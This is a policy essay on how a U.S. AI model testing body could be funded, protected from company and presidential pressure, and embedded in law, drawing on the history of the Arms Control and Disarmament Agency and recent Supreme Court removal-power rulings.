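The budget falls by 40 per cent, but the body's capacity for testing could fall by more. If the body spends $80 million on computers and secure premises that it cannot quickly give up, the other $120 million pays for 120 experts at Thomas's rate of $1 million each. After A leaves, only $40 million remains for staff, so the body loses two-thirds of its experts. To replace A's contribution, the other three companies would each have to pay 67 per cent more, which gives B a good reason to leave next. A may never need to carry out the threat, because staff at the body can work out these losses before deciding how hard to press A about a failed test.

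Thomas's remedy is a compulsory levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $200 billion of computing spending would raise the same $200 million. If A accounts for 20 per cent of that spending and moves half of its share abroad, beyond the levy's reach, revenue falls to $180 million, a loss of 10 per cent instead of 40. Raising the rate to about 0.11 per cent would make up the loss. Since the levy is compulsory, A cannot cut off the money simply because it dislikes a report.

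The levy would need to cover computing that companies do for themselves. Otherwise Google, which trains its models in its own data centres, could pay much less than a rival that rents computing. The levy would also need an act of Congress, so an executive order like the one that stalled could not have created it.

Thomas wants the law to set upper and lower limits on the levy, as percentages of computing spending, so that the body is neither underfunded nor free to grow unchecked. But a percentage gives the body a stake in the industry's growth, which is what Macey worried about. If the body coordinated the kind of slowdown Hassabis mentions and computing spending fell by half, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise only $100 million, just when the body had most to check. The lower limit should therefore be a dollar amount, backed by a reserve that covers about a year of the body's spending.

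Even with a secure budget for the agency, the companies would still control their models and records. Nguyen and colleagues propose multiyear agreements that would cover both funding and access to these. A levy would provide the funding without an agreement, so Congress would have to require access separately by law, with penalties large enough that refusing access would not be cheaper than granting it.

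## Protecting the agency from hostile leaders and budget cuts

Stable funding and a legal right of access would protect an AI body from the companies it oversees, but not from its own government. A president who dislikes an agency's work can usually weaken it without abolishing it, by appointing a director who doubts its mission, leaving the post empty, cutting its budget or no longer listening to it. Presidents did all of these things to ACDA between 1973 and 1992, while the law that created it stayed in force.

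### ACDA from 1973 to 1992

ACDA's trouble started with the 1972 SALT agreements, which its director had helped negotiate. Senator Henry Jackson criticised the agreements, and ACDA's officials loyally defended them. Krepon recounts that the officials took the blame for the loopholes, even though Kissinger had done the most important bargaining through his private channel. In 1973 the White House cut the agency's budget by 30 per cent, a cut that would take a 43 per cent increase to reverse. According to Graham, Nixon's spokesman, Ron Ziegler, called what was left "a research and staffing agency".

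Nixon also changed the agency's personnel. The new director, Fred Iklé, was an accomplished defence intellectual whom Krepon calls "a reliable skeptic". His deputy, John Lehman, came from the NSC staff and had a reputation for fighting hard. New analysts arrived, and the staff began to split between enthusiasts for strategic arms control and its opponents.

Graham nevertheless credits Iklé with restoring the agency by the mid-1970s. The two accounts are compatible, since a sceptic who wants to win arguments inside the government still needs a competent staff. Iklé could rebuild ACDA because Congress had established it in law, and the budget cut did not change that.

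President Carter then pushed the agency the other way. He chose Paul Warnke both to run ACDA and to lead the talks on a second SALT treaty. Warnke was close to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, which Krepon thinks made him more threatening to opponents of Carter's ambitious plans. They attacked him fiercely, and he answered in kind. The Senate confirmed him as chief negotiator by 58 votes to 40, well short of the two-thirds that a treaty would need. He stepped down in late 1978 to avoid distracting from the debate over ratifying the treaty, and two more directors followed before Carter left office. Removal protection would not have helped Warnke, because his president wanted to keep him.

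In the early Reagan years, according to Krepon, ACDA usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to stop agreements, against State Department officials who wanted to make them. This reversed the theory behind the 1961 Act, which was that State would neglect arms control and ACDA would speak up for it. The agency kept its direct access to the president but used it to support the Pentagon, which already had plenty of its own. Reagan had to rely on diplomats to make the case for an agreement.

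ACDA steadied under two later directors, William Burns and Ronald Lehman, but it did not regain its old position. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) describes its weaknesses. The most influential arms control advisers under Reagan and George H. W. Bush had worked at State, which by then also housed most of the negotiators. Experienced staff had left, often for other parts of the government, and the agency had trouble filling its top jobs. Foreign governments increasingly took important business elsewhere. ACDA could also fund much less research than in the 1960s and 1970s.

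The Stimson Center dates the decline to the previous fourteen years, so it began around 1978, under a president who strongly supported arms control. Recent funding increases had not reversed it. *Arms control agency faces uncertain future*, a *Chemical and Engineering News* article from the start of the Clinton administration, also found that the agency's standing had risen and fallen with its director's influence.

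Krepon co-wrote the Stimson assessment and wanted to revive the agency, so he had some reason to emphasise both its problems and its remaining value. But the assessment's examples of that value are specific. ACDA led the work on American options for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a global ban on chemical arms. According to the assessment, the treaty would probably not have been ready to sign without ACDA's technical knowledge and institutional memory. An agency can apparently lose most of its political influence and still do useful work in a field that its rivals neglect.

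### Were presidents entitled to do this?

Elected presidents made these changes, mostly openly, and the 1961 Act allowed them to. Reagan campaigned against Carter's SALT treaty in 1980 and won easily. If ACDA had kept pressing for the kind of agreement he had promised to oppose, his voters could reasonably have objected that unelected staff were working against the policy they had voted for.

The Supreme Court makes the general version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). If one elected person answers for everything the executive branch does, voters know whom to thank or remove, depending on how well officials use their power. That responsibility is less clear when there are officials the president cannot dismiss.

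But insulating an agency can also be a democratic choice. Lewis and Selin, in *Political Control and the Forms of Agency Independence*, accept that agencies' legitimacy depends on their accountability to elected officials, but point out that elected officials have themselves chosen to shield some agencies from politics. The Congress that passes a law shielding an agency, and the president who signs it, have as good a claim to speak for voters as a later president who objects to it.

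A sensible rule would let presidents decide policy but not control what Congress learns about the facts. Reagan was entitled to an ACDA director who advised him against a treaty. He had a much weaker claim to keep Congress from learning whether the United States could verify one, and a 1977 law gave Congress a right to that answer by requiring ACDA to report on verification. Similarly, a president may decide to let a company release a dangerous AI model, because he is accountable for the result, but he should not be able to change the test report or hide it from Congress.

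### Degrees of independence

Lawmakers can protect an agency in several ways besides removal protection. Fixed terms that end in different years slow a takeover. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, with one ending every two years, so if nobody leaves early, a new president needs about eight years to appoint a majority. A board of several members, some from the opposition party, makes it harder to keep a dispute quiet. Lawmakers can also give the agency its own income and have it report directly to Congress.

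In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz (2013) reject the traditional division between independent and executive agencies. They regard all agencies as executive, on a spectrum from more to less independent. On their view, a president may do anything to an agency that his constitutional powers allow unless a statute validly forbids it, and the label "independent" adds no further protection. Supporters of an AI body should therefore assume that the president will get his way on anything the statute doesn't cover.

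The political scientist Jennifer Selin measured the spectrum. For *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin, 2013), she recorded 50 legal features of 321 federal agencies and bureaus. She then estimated independence with a statistical model of the form

*x* = *a* + *b* × *I* + error

where *x* records whether an agency has a certain feature, *I* is its independence, which nobody can observe directly, and *b* is how closely the feature goes with independence. A board at the top of an agency has a large *b*. A clause stating that the head serves at the president's pleasure has a small one, perhaps because everyone assumes this anyway when the law provides no protection.

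Selin gives each agency two scores, both averaging zero across agencies. The first measures legal limits on who may lead the agency and how its leaders may lose their jobs. The second measures how far the agency can make policy without review by outside bodies such as the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that examines agencies' budgets and regulations. The Federal Reserve scored 1.9 on the first and 3.8 on the second. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, which is part of the president's executive office, scored 0.3 and −0.7.

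Selin found that six bureaus inside departments had leaders with removal protection, whereas the statute of the Federal Communications Commission, which most people call independent, had no such protection. The bureaus with the lowest scores for leadership were mostly ones that Congress had never established by law. CAISSI did not exist when she collected her data, but it would almost certainly belong in that group.

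Selin coded statutes, so her scores measure legal protection. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a comparison of European regulators, found that some were independent in practice without formal independence, and that formal independence did not always work in practice. Britain's AISI seems to have more independence in practice than its legal position suggests.

Some evidence suggests that legal independence helps an agency keep good staff. Bednar (2023), in *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, used more than 190 million personnel records to estimate the policymaking capacity of 261 agencies, and found that it was higher in agencies with more structural independence. This fits Gailmard and Patty's argument that experts stay where they expect to have influence. However, average salary is one of the five components of Bednar's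 capacity score, and some of the more independent agencies can set their own pay, which may account for part of the link. Surveys of officials have also suggested the opposite. Bednar's finding does not show that making an existing agency more independent would improve its staff.

### The end of removal protection for regulators

For 90 years the main legal support for independent agencies was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted his own people on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, so he dismissed William Humphrey, a commissioner held over from the previous administration. The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners, because the FTC's work was closer to making laws and judging cases than to executing the law.

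President Trump challenged this arrangement in February 2025 by signing Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. The order requires independent regulatory agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review before publishing them. It also lets OMB adjust the agencies' spending, though it exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Earlier presidents had reviewed other agencies' rules this way but had chosen to leave out the independent commissions. No statute required them to, so Trump was able to end the custom by executive order, as Datla and Revesz's rule would predict.

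Trump also dismissed dozens of officials who had removal protection, including two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their dismissal letters said their continued service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities" and accused neither of misconduct (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

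On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. It held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the FTC makes rules that have the force of law, enforces them through its own hearings, and sues companies on behalf of the United States. He wrote that an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", and that the president must be able to dismiss the people who hold that power.

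Strictly, the decision covers only the FTC. But dozens of commissions have similar protections and powers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove their members at will. The dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies affected. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, because the country has a long tradition of shielding its central bank from politics, a history that a new AI agency would lack. The Court cited that tradition in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, when it refused to let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continues.

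The president could therefore dismiss, at any time, the head or whole board of an AI regulator that writes binding rules or blocks releases. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that the Court had left the agencies' powers intact while making them available to the president, and that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take them back. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) regards his opinion as the starkest account of the ruling's consequences. Congress would in practice be giving any broad power over AI models to whoever is president, including one who wants to use it against a company he distrusts. That is a good reason for the law to let the regulator block a release only on narrow grounds.

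### What Congress can still use

| Tool | Position after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|
| Removal protection | Almost certainly invalid for a body that makes or enforces rules, and uncertain for one that only investigates and reports |
| Fixed or staggered terms | Still lawful, but the president can end a term early |
| Board with members of both parties | Still lawful, but the president can dismiss the opposition's members, as he did at the FTC |
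| Quorum or supermajority vote | Still lawful, but a weakened board may be unable to act |
| Senate approval of appointments | Unchanged |
| Income from a levy | The ruling does not affect it, though OMB may still try to control spending |
| Exemption from White House review | Stronger in a statute than as a custom, but open to challenge |
| Required procedures, records and reports | The safest, because the Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must work |

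A quorum requirement meant to protect an agency can backfire. Suppose an AI board has five members and needs three to act, and the president dismisses three. If companies may release a model unless the board objects, the two remaining members cannot stop any release, which suits a president who wants no restraint. If companies must wait for the board's approval, the same dismissals block every release, so the companies will press the president to fill the seats and the Senate gains leverage over his choices. Requiring approval protects the board better, but it could also delay harmless models for months. A compromise would let the testing staff clear models below a danger threshold set in the law.

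Reporting duties avoid this problem because they don't depend on who runs the agency. ACDA's verification reports are a precedent. A similar law for AI could require the testing body to send Congress its finding on every frontier model within a fixed time. The law could also require the president to explain a dismissal in writing, but that would be a weaker protection. Congress already requires advance notice and reasons for the removal of inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice.

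A body without regulatory powers may still get stronger protection. The Court accepted that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its work, and it cited an older case that treated "investigative and informative" powers as an aid to lawmaking. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* proposes expert agencies that would draft legislation for Congress, have no power over anyone, and answer to Congress alone. A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress could be set up in a similar way.

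The drawback is that such a body would be distant from the executive branch, with no natural place in the president's meetings and possible trouble getting secret intelligence. It would also be legally vulnerable if Congress let it fine companies for refusing access, since that would look like executing the law against private parties. Even a body with modest powers may not be safe. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026) describes the room left for investigative bodies as narrow, and the dissenting justices' list of threatened agencies includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can only recommend changes.

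It may now be easier to protect the head of an embedded unit from removal than the head of a standalone agency. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a cabinet secretary. It had previously let Congress limit the removal of some of them, particularly those with limited duties and no role in making policy. A director who only tests models and reports the results would be a good candidate for this protection. But *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, argues that *Slaughter* in effect also overruled *Morrison v. Olson*, the main modern precedent for such limits. Congress could include removal protection in the statute, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

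These rules support the earlier proposal to give testing to one body and the power to block releases to another. The official who blocks releases will answer to the president whatever Congress prefers. The testers have a chance of legal protection, but they would lose most of it if Congress also made them regulators.

### The American testing centre in 2026

The American testing centre went through much of what happened to ACDA in 1973, but within a few months. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. The centre has had no permanent leader since.

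In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is an unusual request from a company whose models the centre tests, but after the events of June, OpenAI may have preferred predictable technical testing to improvised White House decisions.

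As with ACDA, none of this required changing the law. But ACDA had a statute that kept its structure in place until Iklé could rebuild the agency, and later a legal duty to report to Congress. The centre has neither, so the administration could end its public reports with an instruction. Removal protection might have kept Burns in his job, if it had survived in court, but it would not have stopped Fall from resigning or made anyone publish the reports.

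In the latest change, the centre's officials were informally asked to report to a White House office. Critics see this as a loss of independence. The end of publication makes that loss more serious, because outsiders would have nothing to compare an altered finding with. The centre has also lost two directors in four months, so its staff would find it hard to resist pressure from the White House. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

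On a more hopeful reading, the centre would gain influence. It had no part in the first White House discussions about Mythos. Closer contact could bring its tests to the attention of decision-makers and perhaps bring it more money.

The centre could gain influence over decisions but lose control of its own findings, and at present the risk looks greater than the benefit. When William Foster took ACDA's views to Kennedy's White House, he had a Senate-confirmed post, a legal right to advise the president and defenders in Congress. The centre's new access is informal, and the White House can end it without explanation. There would be more reason for optimism if the centre started publishing again, if its budget rose above $10 million, or if officials cited its tests in a decision on a model. Congress could keep the benefit and remove much of the risk by putting the reporting line into law and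 requiring the centre to send the same findings, unedited, to the relevant committees on the same day.

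## Merging an agency into a department: ACDA inside State

Presidents had weakened ACDA for two decades without abolishing it. Bill Clinton gave it up even though he supported arms control, and its work moved to the State Department, which Congress had created ACDA to bypass.

### How ACDA survived in 1993

When Clinton took office, the State Department and a private commission had both recently recommended dismantling ACDA and moving its work into State. Halsted, who had once run ACDA's public affairs office, wanted Clinton to keep a slimmer version of the agency. He noted in *Arms Proliferation Grows, But Where Are Controls?* that hardly anyone had defended it in public. Tierney (1995) recounts in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that State's inspector general had concluded in December 1992 that ACDA had lost ground to other agencies, but the experts consulted could not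 agree on whether the country still needed a separate agency.

In April 1993 the White House ordered a quick review of ACDA. *The Future of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (White House, 1993) asked how effective ACDA had been, whether a separate agency still served American interests, and what a merger would save. State had already written its paper, but ACDA had five days to write one justifying its existence.

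The other departments kept ACDA independent in 1993. According to Graham, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Energy Department wanted ACDA to stay independent and become stronger, while the White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs' office were sympathetic but neutral. Only State opposed this. In 1961 ACDA's founders expected the Defense Department to be its natural opponent, but by 1993 Defense may have preferred a small separate agency to a larger State Department.

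In 1994 Congress passed the Arms Control and Nonproliferation Act, which was meant to strengthen the agency. ACDA closed less than five years later.

### The price of a treaty

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and Jesse Helms became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He wanted to move ACDA and the agencies for foreign aid and public information into the State Department. Senior State officials proposed much the same plan, but Vice President Al Gore rejected it in February 1995. John Holum, ACDA's director, held off the merger for another two years with support from President Clinton and Gore.

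Helms did not need the votes to abolish ACDA, because he could delay things Clinton wanted. The most important was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had to ratify by early 1997 to be an original member and have the most influence over its inspection rules. Helms could also block appointments. By early 1997 all four of ACDA's assistant directors had left, and Holum had no prospect of getting replacements confirmed.

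Graham recalls that the White House told Holum in December 1996 that ACDA's "independent box" on the organisation chart had to disappear. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and they all favoured negotiating. Clinton announced the merger on 18 April 1997, and the Senate approved the treaty later that month.

In oral histories published by ADST, Dean Rust, who had worked at ACDA for about 25 years, and Stephen Ledogar, an ambassador who depended on the agency for his budget, both describe the merger as a deal with Helms. Bruce Gregory, who worked for an advisory commission on public diplomacy, also describes it this way and adds that Clinton confirmed the bargain in his memoir. The administration presented the merger as part of its programme to make government more efficient, but the account of a deal is hard to doubt because people from different agencies agree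 on it.

ACDA had done much of the work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it lost its independence in exchange for the treaty's approval. That may even have been a reasonable trade. In 2013, Holum himself credited the treaty with making it much easier to deal with Syria's chemical weapons.

### How often Congress and presidents abolish agencies

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis tested the common belief that government agencies live for ever by tracking 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had been terminated. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, though 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. He did not count agencies as terminated if they only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body, but he did count those that lost their identity while some of their work continued elsewhere. ACDA's end was therefore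 ordinary in form, although it came too late to be included in his data.

A follow-up study of 423 of these agencies, Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found a median life of ten years. It also estimated how legal features affect an agency's lifespan. In its statistical model, the median life in years is

*e* raised to the power (2.26 + the sum of the agency's feature scores)

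Creation by statute adds 0.49 to the score, and a separate budget line adds 0.09. ACDA had both, which brings its total to 2.84 and its predicted median lifespan to about 17 years. Under the same model, such an agency has a roughly 29 per cent chance of lasting 37 and a half years, as ACDA did. For an office created without a statute, like the AI testing centre, the predicted median is about ten years.

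Fixed terms for an agency's leaders add 0.43, and a requirement to appoint members of both parties adds 1.16, but having a commission in charge subtracts 0.69. These are associations, and an agency's political support may explain some of them, even though Lewis tried to control for the politics of the agency's creation. They also come from a period when removal protection was still legally valid.

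The politics of ACDA's abolition were less typical. In the 2002 study, the risk of termination rose by about 67 per cent when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created, and it roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Neither was true in 1997. Divided government usually protects agencies because their defenders hold at least one branch, but it also gave Helms bargaining power.

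If Holum had won in 1997, ACDA might still have closed a few years later. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress from 2003 to 2006, and Lewis found that an agency created under one party's control, as ACDA was, is most at risk when the other party has full control.

### What became of the safeguards

ACDA's officials were negotiating from a weak position, but they had some leverage because the options paper for Clinton would still list an independent ACDA as an option, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wanted to bring him a recommendation that everyone supported. ACDA's officials started from the 1961 Senate bill, which would have put the agency inside State, and asked for several protections.

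Access to the president was the last issue to be settled. Holum recalls that State's negotiators found it "shocking, if not laughable" that a subordinate might take a disagreement with the Secretary to the president. He raised it with Albright on the drive to a White House meeting, where they argued opposite sides of an issue, and she agreed on the drive back. A new under secretary for arms control and international security could send the president memos through the Secretary, who had to forward them but could add comments.

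In 1997 the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* predicted that this "unnatural bureaucratic arrangement cannot long endure", because State would control the under secretary's budget, staff and lawyers. In 2013 Holum wrote that the direct line to the president had withered away. He quoted Ratz, who thought it "virtually impossible" for the top arms control official to send the president a view that contradicted the Secretary's. Rust points out that ACDA's directors had rarely appealed to the president over the Secretary's head either. But a Secretary who knows that a colleague can appeal has a reason to compromise first.

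The under secretary's right to attend National Security Council meetings had a weaker legal basis. It rested on a presidential order, which a later president could withdraw without asking Congress. ACDA had asked for a written order, and the White House asked why Clinton's announcement was not enough. After a long argument, Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 65 on 23 June 1998. Graham quotes it as providing that the under secretary "shall be invited" to every council meeting on arms control. The summary in FAS's *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1998) adds that this was at the president's discretion. According to Graham, George W. Bush's administration had no interest in a separate seat.

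The merger plan also created separate bureaus for arms control, which dealt with agreements to limit existing weapons, and nonproliferation, which tried to stop weapons from spreading. They were supposed to handle all such work in the department, but State's European bureau refused to hand over the talks on conventional forces in Europe because they were tied to NATO's expansion. The negotiators let it keep leading them until a review in 1999. The two new bureaus lasted until 2005.

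ACDA's verification staff had worked in their own bureau for 16 years and wanted to keep it, but in the merger they got only an office attached to the under secretary. Congress then intervened, and in 2000 the office became a full bureau with its own basis in law. The bureau was the only safeguard that grew stronger over the next few years. The statute helped, and so did political support. In *Looking Back*, Holum called the bureau "the darling of congressional conservatives".

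By 2013, State had weakened even this protection by combining verification and negotiation under one assistant secretary. Holum objected that the same official could now both want to close a deal and decide whether the United States could verify it.

Graham says the reorganisation plan the administration sent to Congress was not to be changed without further legislation. The State Department still rearranged the bureaus in 2005, after notifying Congress. Holum later said the plan "still exists in law, if not in life".

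### The 2004 inspection and the 2005 reorganisation

John Bolton, a critic of arms control treaties, became under secretary in 2001. In 2004 State's inspector general reviewed the bureaus the merger had produced. The inspectors found unclear lines of authority, unproductive competition and too many managers. The nonproliferation bureau had too much work and the arms control bureau too little. The inspectors recommended merging those two bureaus and giving the verification bureau a narrower job.

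Critics accepted much of this description but blamed the leadership. The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok* describes how, with Bolton's encouragement, the other two bureaus began to intrude on the nonproliferation bureau's work. At one international meeting in 2004, five senior Americans delivered statements, and two of the statements were embarrassingly repetitive. An official who wanted less arms control could also leave the arms control bureau idle and then cite that as a reason to abolish it.

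But there was also a structural problem. In 2009, ten years after the merger, State had still not written down each bureau's responsibilities in its Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's guide to its own organisation.

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced the new structure in July 2005. She said the old bureaus belonged to a different age and the department had to focus on terrorists and smuggling networks. The new structure merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. The verification bureau, which the inspectors had wanted to shrink, took over some arms control work and grew from 126 positions to 143. Narrowing the bureau's role would have required approval from Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved*, but *Reorganization Run Amok* calls this argument a red herring.

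The merged bureau opened on 13 September 2005, the day after consultations with Congress ended. Its three new offices had no employees. Political appointees ran the reorganisation, and five of the 12 offices got acting directors from outside the bureaus' career civil service. Many experienced officials left.

In 2009 GAO examined the results. GAO's *State Department* (2009) compares the bureaus before and after:

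| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff one rank below | 64 | 80 |
| All higher-ranking staff | 91 | 100 |
| Administrative support staff | 44 | 50 |

The department had promised a less top-heavy organisation. It cut senior executives by about a quarter but added more than twice as many people at the next rank, some of whom did similar management jobs. This was arguably a bad result for arms control, because the bureaus lost senior officials who could argue with other departments as equals and saved little on management.

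GAO also checked the reorganisation against eight practices it had found in successful mergers. State generally followed one, strong support from top leadership. It partly followed two, by appointing a team to manage the change and by communicating with staff. It did not involve employees in the planning, set clear principles at the outset, set goals and a timetable, define a coherent mission, or hold managers accountable for the results.

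The audit covers the 2005 reorganisation, not the original merger. It assessed the department's management and did not judge whether American arms control policy got worse. State had set no measurable goals, so GAO could not tell whether the change had worked. The department had cut the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people to four. A State official presented this as an efficiency gain, but it could also be read as a loss of capacity. Within a few years, President Obama's administration was negotiating New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

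### The nuclear agreement with India

Holum illustrates what the country lost in the merger mainly with the US-Indian agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, negotiated from 2005 to 2007. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. State's nonproliferation experts argued that the deal would make the treaty look like a weapon against adversaries that exempted friends. The department as a whole wanted closer ties with India, and the experts lost the argument.

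ACDA had faced the same kind of opposition in the 1960s, when State wanted a nuclear fleet for NATO, but its director could take the argument to the White House. After the merger, Rust says, an issue was "dead" once the Secretary sided with a regional bureau.

Holum concedes that the India agreement "almost certainly" would have gone through even if its critics had reached higher levels. He thinks they might have won better terms, such as an Indian commitment to eventually eliminate its weapons. That seems possible, but a promise with no date would have required little of India and might not have achieved much. An independent ACDA also might not have objected at all, because Bush would have chosen its director, and he had chosen Bolton for the nearest equivalent job.

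The loss in this case was therefore probably a serious hearing for the objections, and perhaps a condition or two. The decision would probably have been the same. But the case set a pattern that outlasted Bush. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former senior officials in the department, point out that the Biden administration, in its final days, removed three Indian nuclear entities from a list that restricts American exports. They think a stronger under secretary might have prevented the removal.

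### The State Department since 2025

In July 2025 the department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus again, this time into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The reorganization plan also gave the under secretary the existing bureaus for counterterrorism and for drugs and law enforcement, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers artificial intelligence among other technologies.

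Schwartz and Wier supported the plan before it took effect. They argued that the main obstacles to arms control were Russia and China, not the number of assistant secretaries in Washington. The old bureaus both had offices for biological weapons, an overlap that was hard to explain to foreigners. Based on 2024 figures, the additions would also double the under secretary's staff, which could bring more influence inside the department. However, an under secretary who also has to deal with drug cartels and terrorists may have less time for arms control. Schwartz and Wier warned that funding and staff would matter more than the organisation chart.

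The senior ranks of the Foreign Service fell from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026 (CBS News, *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*). An inspector general found that the State Department was still spending $3.2 million every two weeks on leave for employees who had received layoff notices the year before (Newhouse 2026, *Cut first, measure later*). Former officials say the layoffs have hurt the American response to the crises over Iran and Ebola (Newhouse 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*).

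These figures cover the whole department, and the former officials are not neutral, so neither source can establish what the new bureau has done for arms control. They do show that a specialised unit is exposed to cuts in its host department, whatever the reasons for those cuts. An independent ACDA might also have been cut in 2025, but Congress would have seen the cuts as a separate item in the budget.

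### The case for absorption

ACDA's critics had stronger arguments than its supporters sometimes admit. John Tierney, who worked at the agency from 1981 to 1993, argued for the Heritage Foundation in 1995 that the Cold War was over, several large treaties had been signed, and too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. He also objected to having an agency whose job was to recommend arms control, since arms control was only one of several ways to protect the country.

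Tierney nevertheless wanted to keep verification independent. He proposed a bipartisan five-member commission, staffed by ACDA experts, to advise the Senate on whether treaties were verifiable.

The merger probably saved little money. Rust, who helped plan it, found very little overlap between the two organisations, and nobody lost their job. The merger did simplify the organisation chart by combining ACDA's four bureaus and one of State's into three, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night*.

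Better cooperation was a more substantial benefit. Before the merger, Rust often had to persuade another nonproliferation officer at State and hope that officer would persuade the official responsible for the country concerned. Afterwards he could talk to that official himself. But his field also narrowed. He had been able to offer a view on perhaps 15 topics each week, and after the merger he was limited to one part of nonproliferation policy.

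Ledogar saw the appeal of a single chain of command, which spares a government from repeating the same dispute at every level before it can take a position abroad. He called the choice close but favoured independence. Rust also preferred a separate agency, but he thought strong bureaus inside State would be enough under an administration that cared about the subject. The Obama administration concluded New START more than a decade after ACDA closed, which supports his view.

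The record after 1999 suggests that merging an agency into a department does limited harm when the president and Secretary of State want its work done, but much more when they don't. An AI testing unit could lose that support quickly, because an administration's attitude to testing can change within months.

### What an AI unit would need in law

Several people have proposed arrangements between a separate agency and an ordinary bureau. Reif, then at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggested a partly independent agency inside State whose director could communicate directly with the president. His model was the National Nuclear Security Administration in the Energy Department. Holum suggested an independent agency that would use State's administrative services but have protected funding. Wulf and colleagues preferred to repair the department itself, with a dedicated arms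 control bureau and a verification bureau that did only what the law required.

For an AI testing unit, which already sits in a department, Reif's model is the closest. ACDA's experience inside State points to some clauses that would help the unit keep its rights to information, publication and access to the president:

- No official may spend money on merging the unit, moving it or reassigning its duties unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Notifying a committee is not enough.
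- The official who certifies test results may not also negotiate agreements with AI companies or promote their exports.
- The unit has its own line in the budget and its own lawyers, so that the host department cannot weaken it through routine administration.
- Only the head needs Senate confirmation, which leaves a hostile senator fewer posts to hold up.
- If another office keeps some of the unit's work temporarily, the exception ends on a fixed date.
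- Before any merger takes effect, the department publishes each office's responsibilities and a staffing plan, with career experts helping to write both. GAO reports two years later on how many specialists have left, how long vacancies have lasted and how often the unit's findings have reached the officials making decisions.

These clauses would not stop a future Congress from trading the unit away, as Clinton and Helms traded ACDA, but they would at least require a public vote on the terms. If supporters can win only one, it should probably be the ban on spending, because officials can neglect a duty to consult for years without much consequence, but they cannot reorganise the unit without spending money.

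## Testing how far ACDA's experience applies to AI

The simplest argument from ACDA's history is that arms control did well while it had its own agency and suffered after the State Department absorbed the agency, so AI safety should have its own agency too. This assumes that ACDA's separation explains why arms control did better before the merger than after, and that overseeing AI companies is enough like controlling missiles for separation to have the same effect.

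### What changed while the law stayed the same

ACDA's directors had much the same legal position from 1961 until the 1990s, but the agency's results varied a great deal, which suggests that separation alone was not enough.

| Years | Home of the arms control staff | The president's attitude | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–68 | ACDA | Kennedy and Johnson wanted agreements | Test ban and Nonproliferation Treaty |
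| 1969–72 | ACDA | Nixon wanted an agreement but let Kissinger run the talks | First SALT agreements |
| 1977–80 | ACDA | Carter had ambitious plans | A second SALT treaty that the Senate never approved |
| 1981–84 | ACDA | Reagan showed little interest at first | No new agreement on strategic weapons |
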